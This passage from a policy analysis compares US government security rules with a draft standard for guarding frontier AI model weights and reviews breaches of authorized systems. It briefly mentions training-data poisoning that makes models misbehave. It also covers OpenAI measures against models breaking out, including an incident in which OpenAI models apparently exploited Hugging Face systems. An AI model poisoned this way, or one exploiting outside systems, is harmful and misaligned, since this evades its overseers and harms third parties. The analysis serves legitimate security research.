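| Hardened rooms with alarms and soundproofing | ICD 705 | Full in a SCIF |
| Intensively vetted staff | Government clearances | Full, with better access to records |
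| Strong encryption between sites | Approved encryption, with NSA-certified devices for contractors | Full |
| No connection to outside networks | IL6 systems connect only to SIPRNet | Partial |
| Physical protection for all cables carrying enclave traffic out of the secure area | Standard SCIF rules protect only cables with unencrypted traffic | Partial |
| Shielded rooms and racks | TEMPEST rules for SCIFs, with no general rule for 100-decibel racks | Partial |
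| Only approved and signed code | Controls on approved software and secure startup, but not on every operation an accelerator runs | Partial |
| Separate enclaves for weights | Separation between agencies' systems, which can be by software alone | Missing |
| Hardware limit on outgoing data | Monitoring and filtering of outgoing data | Missing |
| Accelerators that deny access to their host | No equivalent | Missing |
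| Screening of training data for hidden attacks on models | Screening for ordinary malicious code | Missing |

Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6* notes that an IL6 service connects only to SIPRNet, but that network is large and has many users, so the service is less isolated than the draft requires. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, different government users need only virtual separation within the service. A spy with access to one agency's system might therefore be using the same machines as another agency.

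The first row depends on the classification level. Under a Defense Department rule reproduced in STIG Viewer's *The Mission Owners must select and configure a cloud service offering* (2024), an IL6 facility needs approval only for Secret information, so an IL6 authorization alone does not guarantee a SCIF. The government's rules for Top Secret intelligence systems come closest to the draft.

IL6 therefore does not match any of RAND's levels neatly. A system that meets IL6 has much of the network isolation that RAND requires only at SL5, but it may have no hardware limit on outgoing data, which RAND requires from SL4 up. On RAND's scale, strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, so meeting the IL6 rules alone does not guarantee SL4 and falls well short of SL5. These rules are only a minimum. Agencies can add controls, and some classified systems are surely better protected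 than any public document requires.

The government has rules for rooms, people and networks, which matter for any secret, but it lacks rules for the features that distinguish weights from other secrets, especially their size. A spy can do great damage by smuggling out one page of a document, and even a limit of one megabit per second would let that page through almost instantly. One page's worth of weights would be useless to a thief. A bandwidth limit can therefore protect weights very well, but it hardly protects documents, which probably explains why the government never made it a central measure.

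Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge the third level of their security scale, which should stop organized criminals and insiders, to be within the range of what security-conscious defense contractors already do. They call the fourth and fifth levels "a fundamentally different mode of operation." This suggests that ordinary defense work does not bring a company up to the standard needed against states, although their scale is for research secrets and their remark concerns contractors in general, not classified rooms.

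Classified work offers two practical advantages. Government contractors can get NSA-certified network encryptors, which Thiergart and colleagues consider to be of a higher standard than the commercial devices other developers would have to use. Contractors may also be able to use the Trusted Foundry program, which supplies the defense department with chips from vetted manufacturers. Either could protect weights, but a developer would probably need the government's agreement to use it on its own systems.

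These differences also affect classified customers. Under the draft, all weights of a covered model must stay in enclaves, and every connected facility must meet the full standard. A developer that followed it could not simply deliver its best model to an IL6 cloud, because the copy there would be less protected than the developer's own. It would have to help the agency build an enclave, offer a less capable model, or make an exception.

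### Why AI development is a poor fit for classified systems

The missing measures could in principle be added to the IL6 rules. A harder problem is that methods suited to classified systems can make developing new models very slow. Classified systems mostly store and process information that people read and write, whereas a developer's systems continually produce new models.

Scale is one difficulty, because an enclave for training may need thousands of accelerators and the power and cooling to run them. Every pipe and cable entering the room has to pass through the barrier that ICD 705 requires without compromising it. The Task Force has not settled how separate the power, cooling and fire-suppression systems of different secure areas need to be. But Venado at Los Alamos shows that large computers can be used for classified work, so the difficulty is mainly cost and construction time.

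Spreading one training run across several data centers is harder. The accelerators constantly exchange updates, and the draft would not let these cross between enclaves at full speed. Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative solution in which couriers carry updates between sites on encrypted drives once a day. A courier carrying two terabytes a day moves as much data as a line running at about 185 megabits per second. But each site would have to work for a day without the others' results, whereas training normally combines results every few seconds or minutes. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules and ask for better ideas.

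AI research code also changes faster than code on most classified systems. Testing every new version before use, as happened with Claude Gov, works for an occasional update, but researchers may change their training code many times a day. The draft reduces the amount of code that needs full review by leaving most experiments outside the enclaves. This doesn't help researchers whose experiments need direct access to a covered model's weights, such as those who study how the model works internally, because they would have to send each new version of their code through testing and signing.

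Outside data is the hardest problem to solve. Developers train models on huge quantities of text and code from the internet, where an attacker can plant material that teaches a model to misbehave or leak information under certain conditions. The draft would hold all incoming data in a physically separate staging area, where software would screen it and people would review at least a sample of what the software flagged. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best current detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, but they still require screening, as well as investment in better methods.

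Agencies also import files into classified systems, using special gateways to inspect them. These gateways check for malicious programs and forbidden content, but they were not built to find a harmful pattern spread across millions of ordinary-looking web pages. There is no proven method for finding such patterns that the government could share with developers.

### The missing outside check

The draft omits the government's role in accepting risk and accrediting facilities. On a classified system, a government official accepts the risk, and a government accrediting authority must approve a SCIF. Under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or a site security manager accredits the developer's secure areas.

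This change weakens the standard. A security chief who refuses to approve a new data center may delay a model that the company has spent billions on, and the executives who want the model released can usually fire the security chief. Government officials also face pressure from commanders and agencies that want a system quickly, but the developer doesn't pay their salaries. The company also decides which models the standard covers. If the rules became inconvenient, it could raise the capability threshold and take a model out of the enclaves without breaking the standard.

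The SL5 Task Force has a practical reason for choosing self-certification. The government accredits rooms for classified information, so a developer whose enclave contains only its own weights has no obvious official to ask for accreditation. The Task Force lists as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

A private auditor is the most obvious alternative. Gekker and colleagues collected expert rankings that placed methods for auditing AI companies seventh in importance and specifications for top-tier "red teams" second in cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such services and could profit from these recommendations.

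An audit is useful only if the auditor can see the systems, and Anthropic disputed RAND's assessment partly because RAND did not have that access. A rule giving a qualified outsider full access would resolve that kind of dispute. It would also create another group of people who know exactly how a developer protects its weights, and foreign intelligence services would try to recruit them.

### The option of SL5 within six months

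Many people in the field doubt that a developer could adopt all this and remain competitive. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and some of the chips and detection methods in the draft still don't exist. In *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the newsletter writer multipliercg reports that developers' security teams want stronger protection but are trying not to slow development.

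Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose algorithms fell six months behind because of a delay would need about 1.7 times as much computing power as its rivals to match them. Participants in their study mostly agreed that the strongest measures were costly, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

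The SL5 Task Force replies that it only wants developers to have the option of working at SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. A developer would build suitable facilities, order suitable chips and prepare its staff in advance, but would keep working normally until its models became valuable or dangerous enough to justify the restrictions.

This answers much of the objection about speed, because the daily restrictions would begin only after the decision. The restrictions should also cost less by then if the developer earns most of its money from internal research, since an isolated network prevents it from serving the public but not from running a model in-house. The preparation is still expensive, and a company would have to pay for it years before knowing whether it would use the option. Chip designers have to include the security features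 before they finalize a design, and a building without the right walls and shielding is hard to convert later.

The option also provides no protection until the developer activates it. A state that steals the weights during the six months of preparation keeps them, and an intruder already hidden in the developer's systems could try to get malicious code or hardware into the new network during the move. The developer would therefore have to decide at least six months before the first model that needs SL5, when it has weaker evidence of danger and more commercial reason to wait.

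Even so, the schedule may be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues quote a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its next generation. If he is right, by early 2028 developers will reach the stage that SL5 is mainly meant for, possibly before any of them can activate it.

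## How well authorized systems have resisted state attackers and insiders

The second premise is that systems meeting the government's rules resist state attackers in practice, including the spies those states recruit. The public record contradicts this for unclassified systems, which state hackers have repeatedly broken into. The evidence on classified systems is less clear. Few break-ins by outsiders are public, but agencies seldom disclose what happens on classified networks, and people with clearances have removed large amounts of secret material.

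| Case | Rules in force | What was lost | Would following the rules have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email theft from Microsoft's cloud, 2023 | Probably FedRAMP | About 60,000 emails from the State Department alone | Not reliably |
| Engineers in China supporting defense clouds, until 2025 | IL4 and IL5 | No known theft | Probably |
| Theft from a Navy contractor, 2018 | A contract clause, without an authorization | 614 gigabytes of data on undersea warfare | Possibly |
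| Theft of CIA hacking tools, 2016 | Rules for classified networks | Up to 34 terabytes | Probably, or revealed it sooner |
| Jack Teixeira's leaks, 2022 to 2023 | Top Secret clearance and network | Hundreds of documents | It would have ended them months earlier |
| Breach of the Air Force's Cloud One, 2026 | Defense authorization, level not public | Unknown | Unknown |

### The 2023 theft of officials' email

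In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read senior US officials' email in Microsoft's cloud. The victims included the commerce secretary, the ambassador to China and staff preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the government. The hackers reached mailboxes at 22 organizations and had access to some for at least six weeks.

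Microsoft's cloud admits anyone who presents a valid token, a digital pass that Microsoft signs with a secret key. The hackers had one of these keys, so they could make their own tokens. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw made it work for government and business mailboxes too. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after a major outage linked to the process.

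The board concluded that the theft was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other large cloud companies had defenses that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, recorded the passes it issued, as far as possible, so that it could recognize a forgery.

The board does not name the authorization in force, but the State Department had bought a license for government agencies, so its email service was probably authorized under FedRAMP. Even full compliance might not have stopped the hackers, because the board found that federal rules did not consistently require sound handling of keys and tokens. NIST's catalog has a control on cryptographic keys, SC-12, but it leaves the requirements for storing and destroying them blank. The stolen key also belonged to a consumer system that was probably outside the government service's authorization boundary.

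The State Department discovered the theft before Microsoft did. Its security team had written a custom alert that used detailed logs, which Microsoft provided only with a premium license. The Commerce Department did not have that license, so Microsoft had not kept the same records of earlier activity in the department's mailboxes. The board recommended that FedRAMP require providers to give customers such logs at no extra cost.

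Microsoft investigated 46 theories about the theft of the key, but nine months later it still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained it. If a state stole an AI developer's weights, the developer might also be unable to explain how, although copying terabytes should leave more traces than copying a key.

### Engineers in China and their escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems at IL4 and IL5, the levels for sensitive unclassified information. The department's rules bar foreign persons from accessing such data. Microsoft worked around this with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances. An engineer would briefly describe a task, such as installing an update, and the escort would paste the engineer's commands into the government's system.

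A clearance is evidence that escorts are trustworthy, but not that they understand what they are pasting. One advertisement for the job, with pay from $18 an hour, required a Secret clearance but listed specific technical skills only as preferred. An escort at that contractor said its team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with staff in China. A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system said escorts would not recognize a malicious program with a harmless name.

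Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data, that escorts received training, and that an internal review checked requests for signs of danger. The case shows that the department was exposed to China for years without its leaders knowing, but ProPublica found no known attack through the arrangement.

Existing rules could have prevented this. Besides the ban on foreign access, NIST guidelines for maintenance work called for "technically qualified" escorts. But the people who approve a system depend heavily on what the provider tells them. Microsoft says it disclosed the arrangement, but ProPublica obtained a security plan the company had submitted to the department and found no mention of China or foreign engineers.

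Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for defense work in July 2025. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern, an outside audit, and an investigation into whether the engineers had hidden anything in the code. According to ProPublica, he said Microsoft had designed the program to comply with contracting rules, but the program had exposed the department to "unacceptable risk".

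The department tightened its rules in September. According to ProPublica, foreign support staff must now come from "non-adversarial countries", escorts must understand the technology they give access to, and logs must identify the escort and the foreign worker and record the commands. Congress later wrote a ban on China-based staff into law. The Pentagon did not answer ProPublica's request for an update on its investigation and audit, so the public still doesn't know whether the engineers did any harm.

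### Breaches of federal systems in November 2026

The newest case involves Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. Stone and Satter (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, reported that staff upgrading the system had discovered an intrusion in about the month before the article appeared, and that it could put a large amount of sensitive tactical, personnel and logistics data at risk.

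ThreatRoundup's *Air Force's Cloud One Breached, Joining a Week of Federal Hacks* (2026) reports that one source blamed an unidentified software flaw for the breach, but that nobody has confirmed who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they took any data. The Air Force would not comment on which systems they had reached. Without knowing the flaw or the impact level, outsiders cannot judge whether the rules were inadequate or the operators broke them.

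ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026) describes the Air Force breach as a minor nuisance that affected no mission-critical or classified systems. The same week, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence confirmed a breach of an unclassified system for intelligence from public sources (Starks, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, 2026). A person familiar with that breach said it had not affected classified systems either (DiMolfetta, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, 2026).

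Both incidents fit the pattern of failures on unclassified systems, but that conclusion relies on early assurances, which may prove wrong. In September 2023, Microsoft published a likely explanation for how its key was stolen, then found no evidence for it and took six months to correct the statement.

### Defense designs on contractors' own networks

Contractors keep much of their design work on their own unclassified networks, which do not need an authorization to operate. Since the end of 2017, a contract clause has required them to meet 110 NIST security requirements, and they have mostly assessed their own compliance. The Defense Department's program for checking those assessments is now partly on hold.

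In early 2018, Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from a contractor working for the Navy's undersea warfare center, The Washington Post reported that June. The data included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines. The contractor kept the data on its unclassified network, although officials told the Post that the material together could be considered classified. If the Navy had classified the collection, the contractor would have had to keep it on an isolated network, which would have made remote theft much harder. It is not publicly known whether the contractor followed the other security rules.

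The hackers removed more data than they would have needed to steal the weights of a trillion-parameter model, which can be compressed to 500 gigabytes.

A Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with hackers in China who spent several years stealing designs for military aircraft, including Boeing's C-17 transport plane. Much of the theft took place before the Defense Department had a general cybersecurity clause for contractors.

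In February 2022, the FBI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Russian state hackers had regularly targeted cleared defense contractors for two years. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least six months. They obtained sensitive but unclassified information, largely with common methods such as deceptive emails and guessed passwords. Multifactor authentication, which the rules already required, would have stopped some of these attacks. The Defense Department's inspector general had found in 2019 that the contractors it audited did not use it consistently.

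These contractors had facility clearances, so the government had examined their ownership and key managers. That review did not secure their ordinary networks. An AI developer with a small classified business and a large commercial one would be in a similar position.

### Leaks by cleared insiders

Jack Teixeira, a junior computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance and access to an isolated intelligence network so that he could maintain systems. His job did not require him to study the intelligence reports stored there. From 2022 until his arrest in April 2023, he shared classified material about the war in Ukraine and other subjects with people he knew on Discord, a chat service. He first typed out passages and later posted photographs of printed documents. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

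He had passed vetting even though his high school had once suspended him over remarks about weapons. His colleagues knew more than the vetting investigators did. According to the Air Force inspector general's December 2023 report, supervisors had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need and had told him to stop. Some people in the unit deliberately did not report everything they knew. Nobody monitored what the night shift printed. The inspector general concluded that proper reporting would probably have ended the leaks several months earlier.

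Teixeira took only a small amount of data, so a 2016 theft at the CIA is a closer parallel to stealing model weights. Joshua Schulte, an engineer, copied the agency's hacking tools from the isolated network where its programmers developed them. He gave the tools to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in March 2017. A jury convicted him in 2022.

According to an internal CIA review, which Senator Ron Wyden released in part in 2020, Schulte took an estimated 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes of data. Thirty-four terabytes would hold 17 copies of a two-terabyte model. Users of the network shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on copying files to removable drives. The network also didn't monitor its users, so the agency learned of the loss only about a year later, from WikiLeaks. If a foreign state had received the files and kept them secret, the CIA might still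 not have known about the loss, according to the review.

These were ordinary weaknesses, and measures that agencies used elsewhere would have made the theft harder or revealed it sooner. Such measures tend to be weakest on development networks, where programmers want broad access and freedom to make changes. AI researchers want the same access and freedom on the systems that hold their models.

Teixeira and Schulte acted on their own, but a spy backed by an intelligence service can stay hidden for much longer. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off for more than twenty years before his arrest in 2001. China may also know whom to try to recruit. About a decade ago, according to ProPublica, a theft attributed to Chinese state hackers exposed personal information on more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for security clearances. Applicants' answers on clearance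 forms would help a recruiter find people to pressure.

### What the lack of public break-ins can show

States have crossed air gaps. In 2008, a foreign intelligence service used an infected flash drive to get malicious software onto classified US military networks, as Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn disclosed two years later. The Stuxnet malware, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges controlled by computers without an internet connection. Removing terabytes of data is harder than getting software in, however, and there is no public case of outsiders removing a file that large from an air-gapped US system.

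This absence is only weak evidence that such systems are secure. Breaches of classified networks are usually classified too, whereas a commercial cloud provider, its customers or outside researchers may notice a breach of the cloud, and several of them have reasons or duties to disclose it. There are also far more unclassified systems, so one would expect more failures among them even if both kinds were equally secure.

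If each theft from a classified system had a 5% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that none of ten thefts became public would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. For fifty thefts, it would be about 8%. The absence of publicly known thefts is therefore evidence against frequent large thefts, but it is compatible with several successful ones. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody outside the government can estimate the true figure.

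The record is even less informative about model weights. Classified systems have held leading models only since about 2024, so states have had little time to steal them there, and a state that succeeded would have no reason to announce it.

Isolation probably still helps. The hackers who stole the officials' email worked remotely through a service that anyone on the internet could reach, and an air gap would have forced them to use slower and riskier methods. Isolation does less against people who already have access, and the CIA case shows that they can remove as much data as a model's weights contain.

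### Whether compliance makes systems harder to break into

Critics argue that the federal rules reward paperwork. Their best recent example is Microsoft's GCC High, a set of cloud services for highly sensitive unclassified data, which ProPublica investigated in March 2026. In 2020, FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how the service encrypts data as it moves between servers. They suggested that Microsoft start with email, but according to one former reviewer, they never got the detail they needed even for that.

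In late 2024, an internal report recorded the reviewers' "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized the service anyway, with a warning to agencies, largely because much of the government already used it. Tony Sager, a former NSA computer scientist who sat on the Cyber Safety Review Board, called the process "security theater". Carroll similarly wrote of compliance theater in defense approvals.

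The outside assessors have a conflict of interest because the company under review hires and pays them. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted to FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos says it stands by its official assessment. FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, so it can do little checking of its own while approving services at a record pace.

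Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation and fixed problems where possible, and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it requested. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, says that the program has since strengthened its oversight. The agency also says that FedRAMP's role is to judge whether a provider has supplied enough information for agencies to use the service. By that description, authorization did not mean that FedRAMP had found a service able to resist a foreign intelligence agency.

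A better defense of the rules is that authorized companies might have had even more breaches without them, so the breaches alone prove little. Locked server rooms, access logs and yearly assessments probably prevent some attacks, but prevented attacks seldom make the news.

The 2023 theft allows a partial comparison of two systems at Microsoft, which had automated key replacement in its system for businesses and governments but not in its consumer system. One would expect this difference if demanding customers improve security, but the board does not credit the rules for it, and private businesses also used the better system. The improvement did not protect the government's email, because the hackers used a key from the consumer system to get into the stronger one.

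Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sold authorized services to the government, but the board found large differences in how they protected keys and tokens. The companies' own decisions therefore mattered more to that protection than the requirements they shared. The board still wanted to keep FedRAMP and improve it through regular reviews of older authorizations and special reviews after serious incidents.

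No public study seems to have measured how much FedRAMP or a defense authorization reduces break-ins by states. Counting reported breaches would not be enough, because companies with better logs discover more of them. A fairer test would have the same skilled team attack similar systems with and without an authorization, or one system before and after it is authorized.

The government has published some tests against simulated state attackers, but they don't compare systems subject to federal security rules with systems that aren't. In 2023, a CISA team imitating state hackers broke into a federal civilian agency and went unnoticed for about five months. The test shows that an agency subject to the rules can miss a capable intruder, but not whether the rules helped.

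The British government reports that organizations with its basic Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims for cyberattacks, which is the nearest figure for the effect of compliance. Some of that gap must be due to careful organizations being more likely to seek the certificate. Most of the claims also follow attacks by criminals, who can move on to an easier victim, whereas a state that wants a particular model has to attack someone who holds it.

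## Whether classified work improves security on the developer's own systems

A state that wants a model will look for the easiest copy to steal, which is unlikely to be the one behind a government air gap. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, that classified work also makes the development copies safer.

### Why the least protected copy matters most

A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a state has a 20% chance each year of stealing the weights from the development systems and a 1% chance of stealing them from a classified system, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that neither copy is stolen in a given year is 0.80 × 0.99, or 79.2%, so the chance that at least one is stolen is 20.8%.

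| Situation | Risk to development copies | Risk to classified copy | Chance of losing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classified copy | 20% | None | 20.0% |
| Starting point | 20% | 1% | 20.8% |
| Classified copy ten times safer | 20% | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| Development copies twice as safe | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |

Making the classified copy ten times safer lowers the total risk by 0.7 percentage points. The developer could achieve the same reduction by lowering the risk to its development copies from 20% to about 19.3%.

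The example also shows that a classified customer makes theft slightly more likely at first, because it adds a copy of the weights. To offset this, the risk to the development copies would have to fall from 20% to 19.2%, which is a small improvement, but something has to cause it.

The assumption of independence hardly affects the result. The total would be 20% if the state stole the classified copy only in years when it also stole a development copy, and 21% if the two thefts never happened in the same year. The attacker's choice of target could matter more, since a foreign service that finds the classified system too difficult may put its effort into the development systems instead.

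Some development copies have been far easier to reach than any copy in a government facility. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although she expected developers to move them into data centers. Deleting such a copy would probably reduce the risk of theft more than any further protection for a classified server.

Anthropic (2026) reasons similarly in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. It writes that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link", so it has to get many small things right. It aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but does not publish the list's details.

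### How improvements could spread, and what stops them

Engineers may carry security practices from classified systems to commercial ones, but only if the same people work on both. Someone who installs a model on an isolated network gets used to strict logging, signed software and approval by a second person, and may write tools that also work in a commercial data center. Anthropic's staff had no access to the classified copy after delivery, so they had little chance to learn from running it. OpenAI's agreement puts cleared engineers on site, which gives them a better chance to learn, but they can't share anything classified with colleagues who lack clearances.

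Classified work can also take security engineers away from the developer's own systems. Security staff are scarce enough that Anthropic postponed one of its long-term security projects in May 2026 to speed up more basic improvements. A company that assigns its best security engineers to a government deployment may leave its training clusters worse protected for a while.

Classified work can improve the developer's own systems more automatically when they share software with the classified service. If a developer maintains one version of its product for all customers and a government assessor finds a flaw, the fix reaches everyone. DISA encourages this by expecting a Secret-level service to match the commercial one closely. But the shared software is mostly for delivering the model to customers. Researchers train and store new models with other software, which the assessor may never examine.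 National security customers may also get a separate model, as they did with Anthropic's Claude Gov.

The effect is weaker if another company holds the authorization. An assessor who reviews Palantir's platform on Amazon's cloud reports problems to those companies, and Anthropic may never hear of them. Anthropic could still benefit if Amazon fixed the same problems in the commercial data centers where it hosts Claude.

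Threat intelligence is the most promising way for classified work to improve security on the developer's own systems, because it can concern the whole company. If an agency warns a developer that foreign spies are approaching its storage engineers, the warning helps to protect every copy of the model weights those engineers can reach. But this link is still weak. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of threat information and incident reports as the second most important priority for AI security. Gekker and colleagues treat government sharing of classified intelligence with AI companies as something still to be built.

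A developer can receive such warnings without a classified contract. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA publicly warned about distillation. A contract helps most when the intelligence is too sensitive to publish and the developer needs cleared staff to receive it. Even then, those staff may have to ask uncleared engineers to change a system without telling them why.

Secure buildings are harder to share between government work and the developer's own. A developer that has built a SCIF has learned how to plan one and could store its own weights in a similar room. But it generally can't put its research in the government's environment, because DISA's rules exclude internal corporate work. A fully closed research site would also have to be near a large data center, and Thiergart doubts that leading engineers would agree to "move to the desert".

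Government demand could also encourage manufacturers to make better chips, such as those that hide weights from whoever operates the machine. A developer could then buy the same chips for its own clusters. But banks and other private customers want this protection too, and classified systems are a small part of the market. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) included a possible study of using such chips throughout a model's development, but the company chose two other projects in April.

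Security measures can slow research, which limits all of these links. A measure may cause little delay on a classified server that runs one finished model for months, but a lot on a cluster where hundreds of researchers change code every day. A developer can satisfy a classified customer by adopting the measure only on the customer's system.

### What developers say caused their upgrades

If classified customers were an important cause of better security, developers would probably mention them sometimes, or upgrade their security soon after starting classified work. The four leading developers with classified agreements have all changed their public security commitments since 2025.

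| Developer | Classified work | Recent security commitment | Main reason the developer gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From November 2024; removal ordered in March 2026 | Protection against non-state thieves (May 2025); new data-center goals (October 2026) | Dangerous model abilities; its growing data centers |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 in Microsoft's classified cloud from May 2024; its own agreement with the department in February 2026 | Stronger protection and encryption of weights (August 2026) | A model's hacking ability; a security incident |
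| Google DeepMind | Google's classified cloud authorized by May 2025; AI agreement in May 2026 | Higher minimum security for dangerous models (April 2026) | Harm that stolen models could do, weighed against costs to innovation |
| xAI | Agreement through its parent, SpaceX, in May 2026 | Controls based on a standard for government contractors (June 2026) | None for this change |

OpenAI made the largest documented security upgrade. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI introduced stricter network limits, isolated test environments, and better protection and encryption of weights. It paused any internal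 work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a second cause, an incident in which other OpenAI models had apparently exploited systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had since paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

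Most of these measures are meant to stop a model from breaking out, although encryption and limits on internet access also make theft harder. OpenAI had held its classified agreement for about six months by then, and neither announcement cites the agreement as a reason. The upgrade shows that a developer will slow its own research for security when it considers the danger immediate. No developer has reported a similar delay to meet the needs of a classified customer.

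OpenAI made this link between abilities and safeguards in the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, before it had a classified agreement of its own. The April 2025 version requires sufficient safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it.

Google is a good test because it has long experience with classified systems. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, first recommended security levels for its models in February 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that people with access to the weights can remove most safeguards. In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced "Security Level 2+", which combines RAND's SL2 with added defenses against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The framework recommends at least this level for models that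 could greatly help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as a higher standard than before.

It still falls well short of protecting against states. Google DeepMind acknowledges that states might want a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but judges that higher security is probably not worth the "costs to innovation", partly because defenders could adapt after a theft. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially sped up AI progress and SL4 for models that can fully replace a team of AI researchers. It adds that these recommendations will work only if the whole field follows them.

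Google's actual security may often exceed these minimums, as the framework points out. Even so, Google holds Top Secret cloud authorizations but recommends little more than SL2 for some of its most dangerous models. A lack of expertise is probably not the main obstacle, since Google knows a great deal about isolated systems. It has decided that stricter protection for these models would cost too much, and its classified business has not changed that judgment.

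### xAI's move to a contractors' standard

The best evidence for an effect of government work comes from xAI. In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) claimed that the company's security could stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. One critic concluded in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the framework as a whole would reduce risk very little. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) repeated the security claim on December 31 and added three examples of measures: encrypted weights, role-based access, and real-time monitoring for unauthorized transfers.

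The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), goes further and bases the company's security on NIST 800-171, the standard that defense contractors must follow for sensitive unclassified information. xAI also promises to maintain a written security goal that names the attackers it plans for, including state-sponsored ones. The framework took effect on June 30, two months after the Department of War announced its classified agreement with SpaceX.

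This looks like the spillover that the fourth premise predicts, since a standard written for government information now guides how a developer protects its own weights, but there are other plausible explanations. SpaceX is an established defense contractor that probably followed the standard already, so xAI may have adopted its parent's rules without any request from a classified customer. xAI also takes its risk categories from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, so it may have rewritten the security section for European regulators.

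The practical effect is also uncertain, because state hackers have repeatedly broken into the networks of contractors bound by the same standard. Naming states as possible attackers does not mean a developer can stop them, and xAI no longer says which attackers its current measures can withstand.

### Anthropic after it lost Pentagon work

A rough before-and-after comparison is possible for Anthropic, which began working on classified networks in November 2024 and introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. The timing is consistent with classified customers having helped bring about these protections, but those customers worry mainly about foreign states, and Anthropic designed the protections against non-state attackers.

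Anthropic credits its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules from September 2023, for its ASL-3 protections. It calls the policy a "forcing function", meaning that a public promise made many departments work together on the protections. The company has an interest in praising its own policy, but the explanation fits the dates.

If classified customers had been the main reason for Anthropic's security work, the company might have set less ambitious security goals after the March 2026 removal order.

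| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Replaced its policy, dropping the earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate |
| April 2 | Started two long-term projects: a small test version of a highly secure research environment, and a way to verify which weights produced an answer |
| May 5 | Postponed the first phase of the secure environment from May to September |
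| October 19 | Reported working prototypes from both projects and added goals for physical security in data centers and for the security of its computing platform |

Anthropic weakened its promise in February, before the removal order, and gave a different reason for doing so. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy required the company to pause if it could not put the necessary protections in place in time.

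Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) says that a pause by one company could make the world less safe if less careful developers carried on. It now recommends security roughly at SL4 for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research or replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level alone. It calls its roadmap goals "not hard commitments" and admits that work on them can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities.

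The delay in May did come after the order. Anthropic said it wanted to use the staff and resources for its list of basic improvements, which it expected to make its models safer sooner. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks, the security method most typical of classified systems, were feasible within one or two years.

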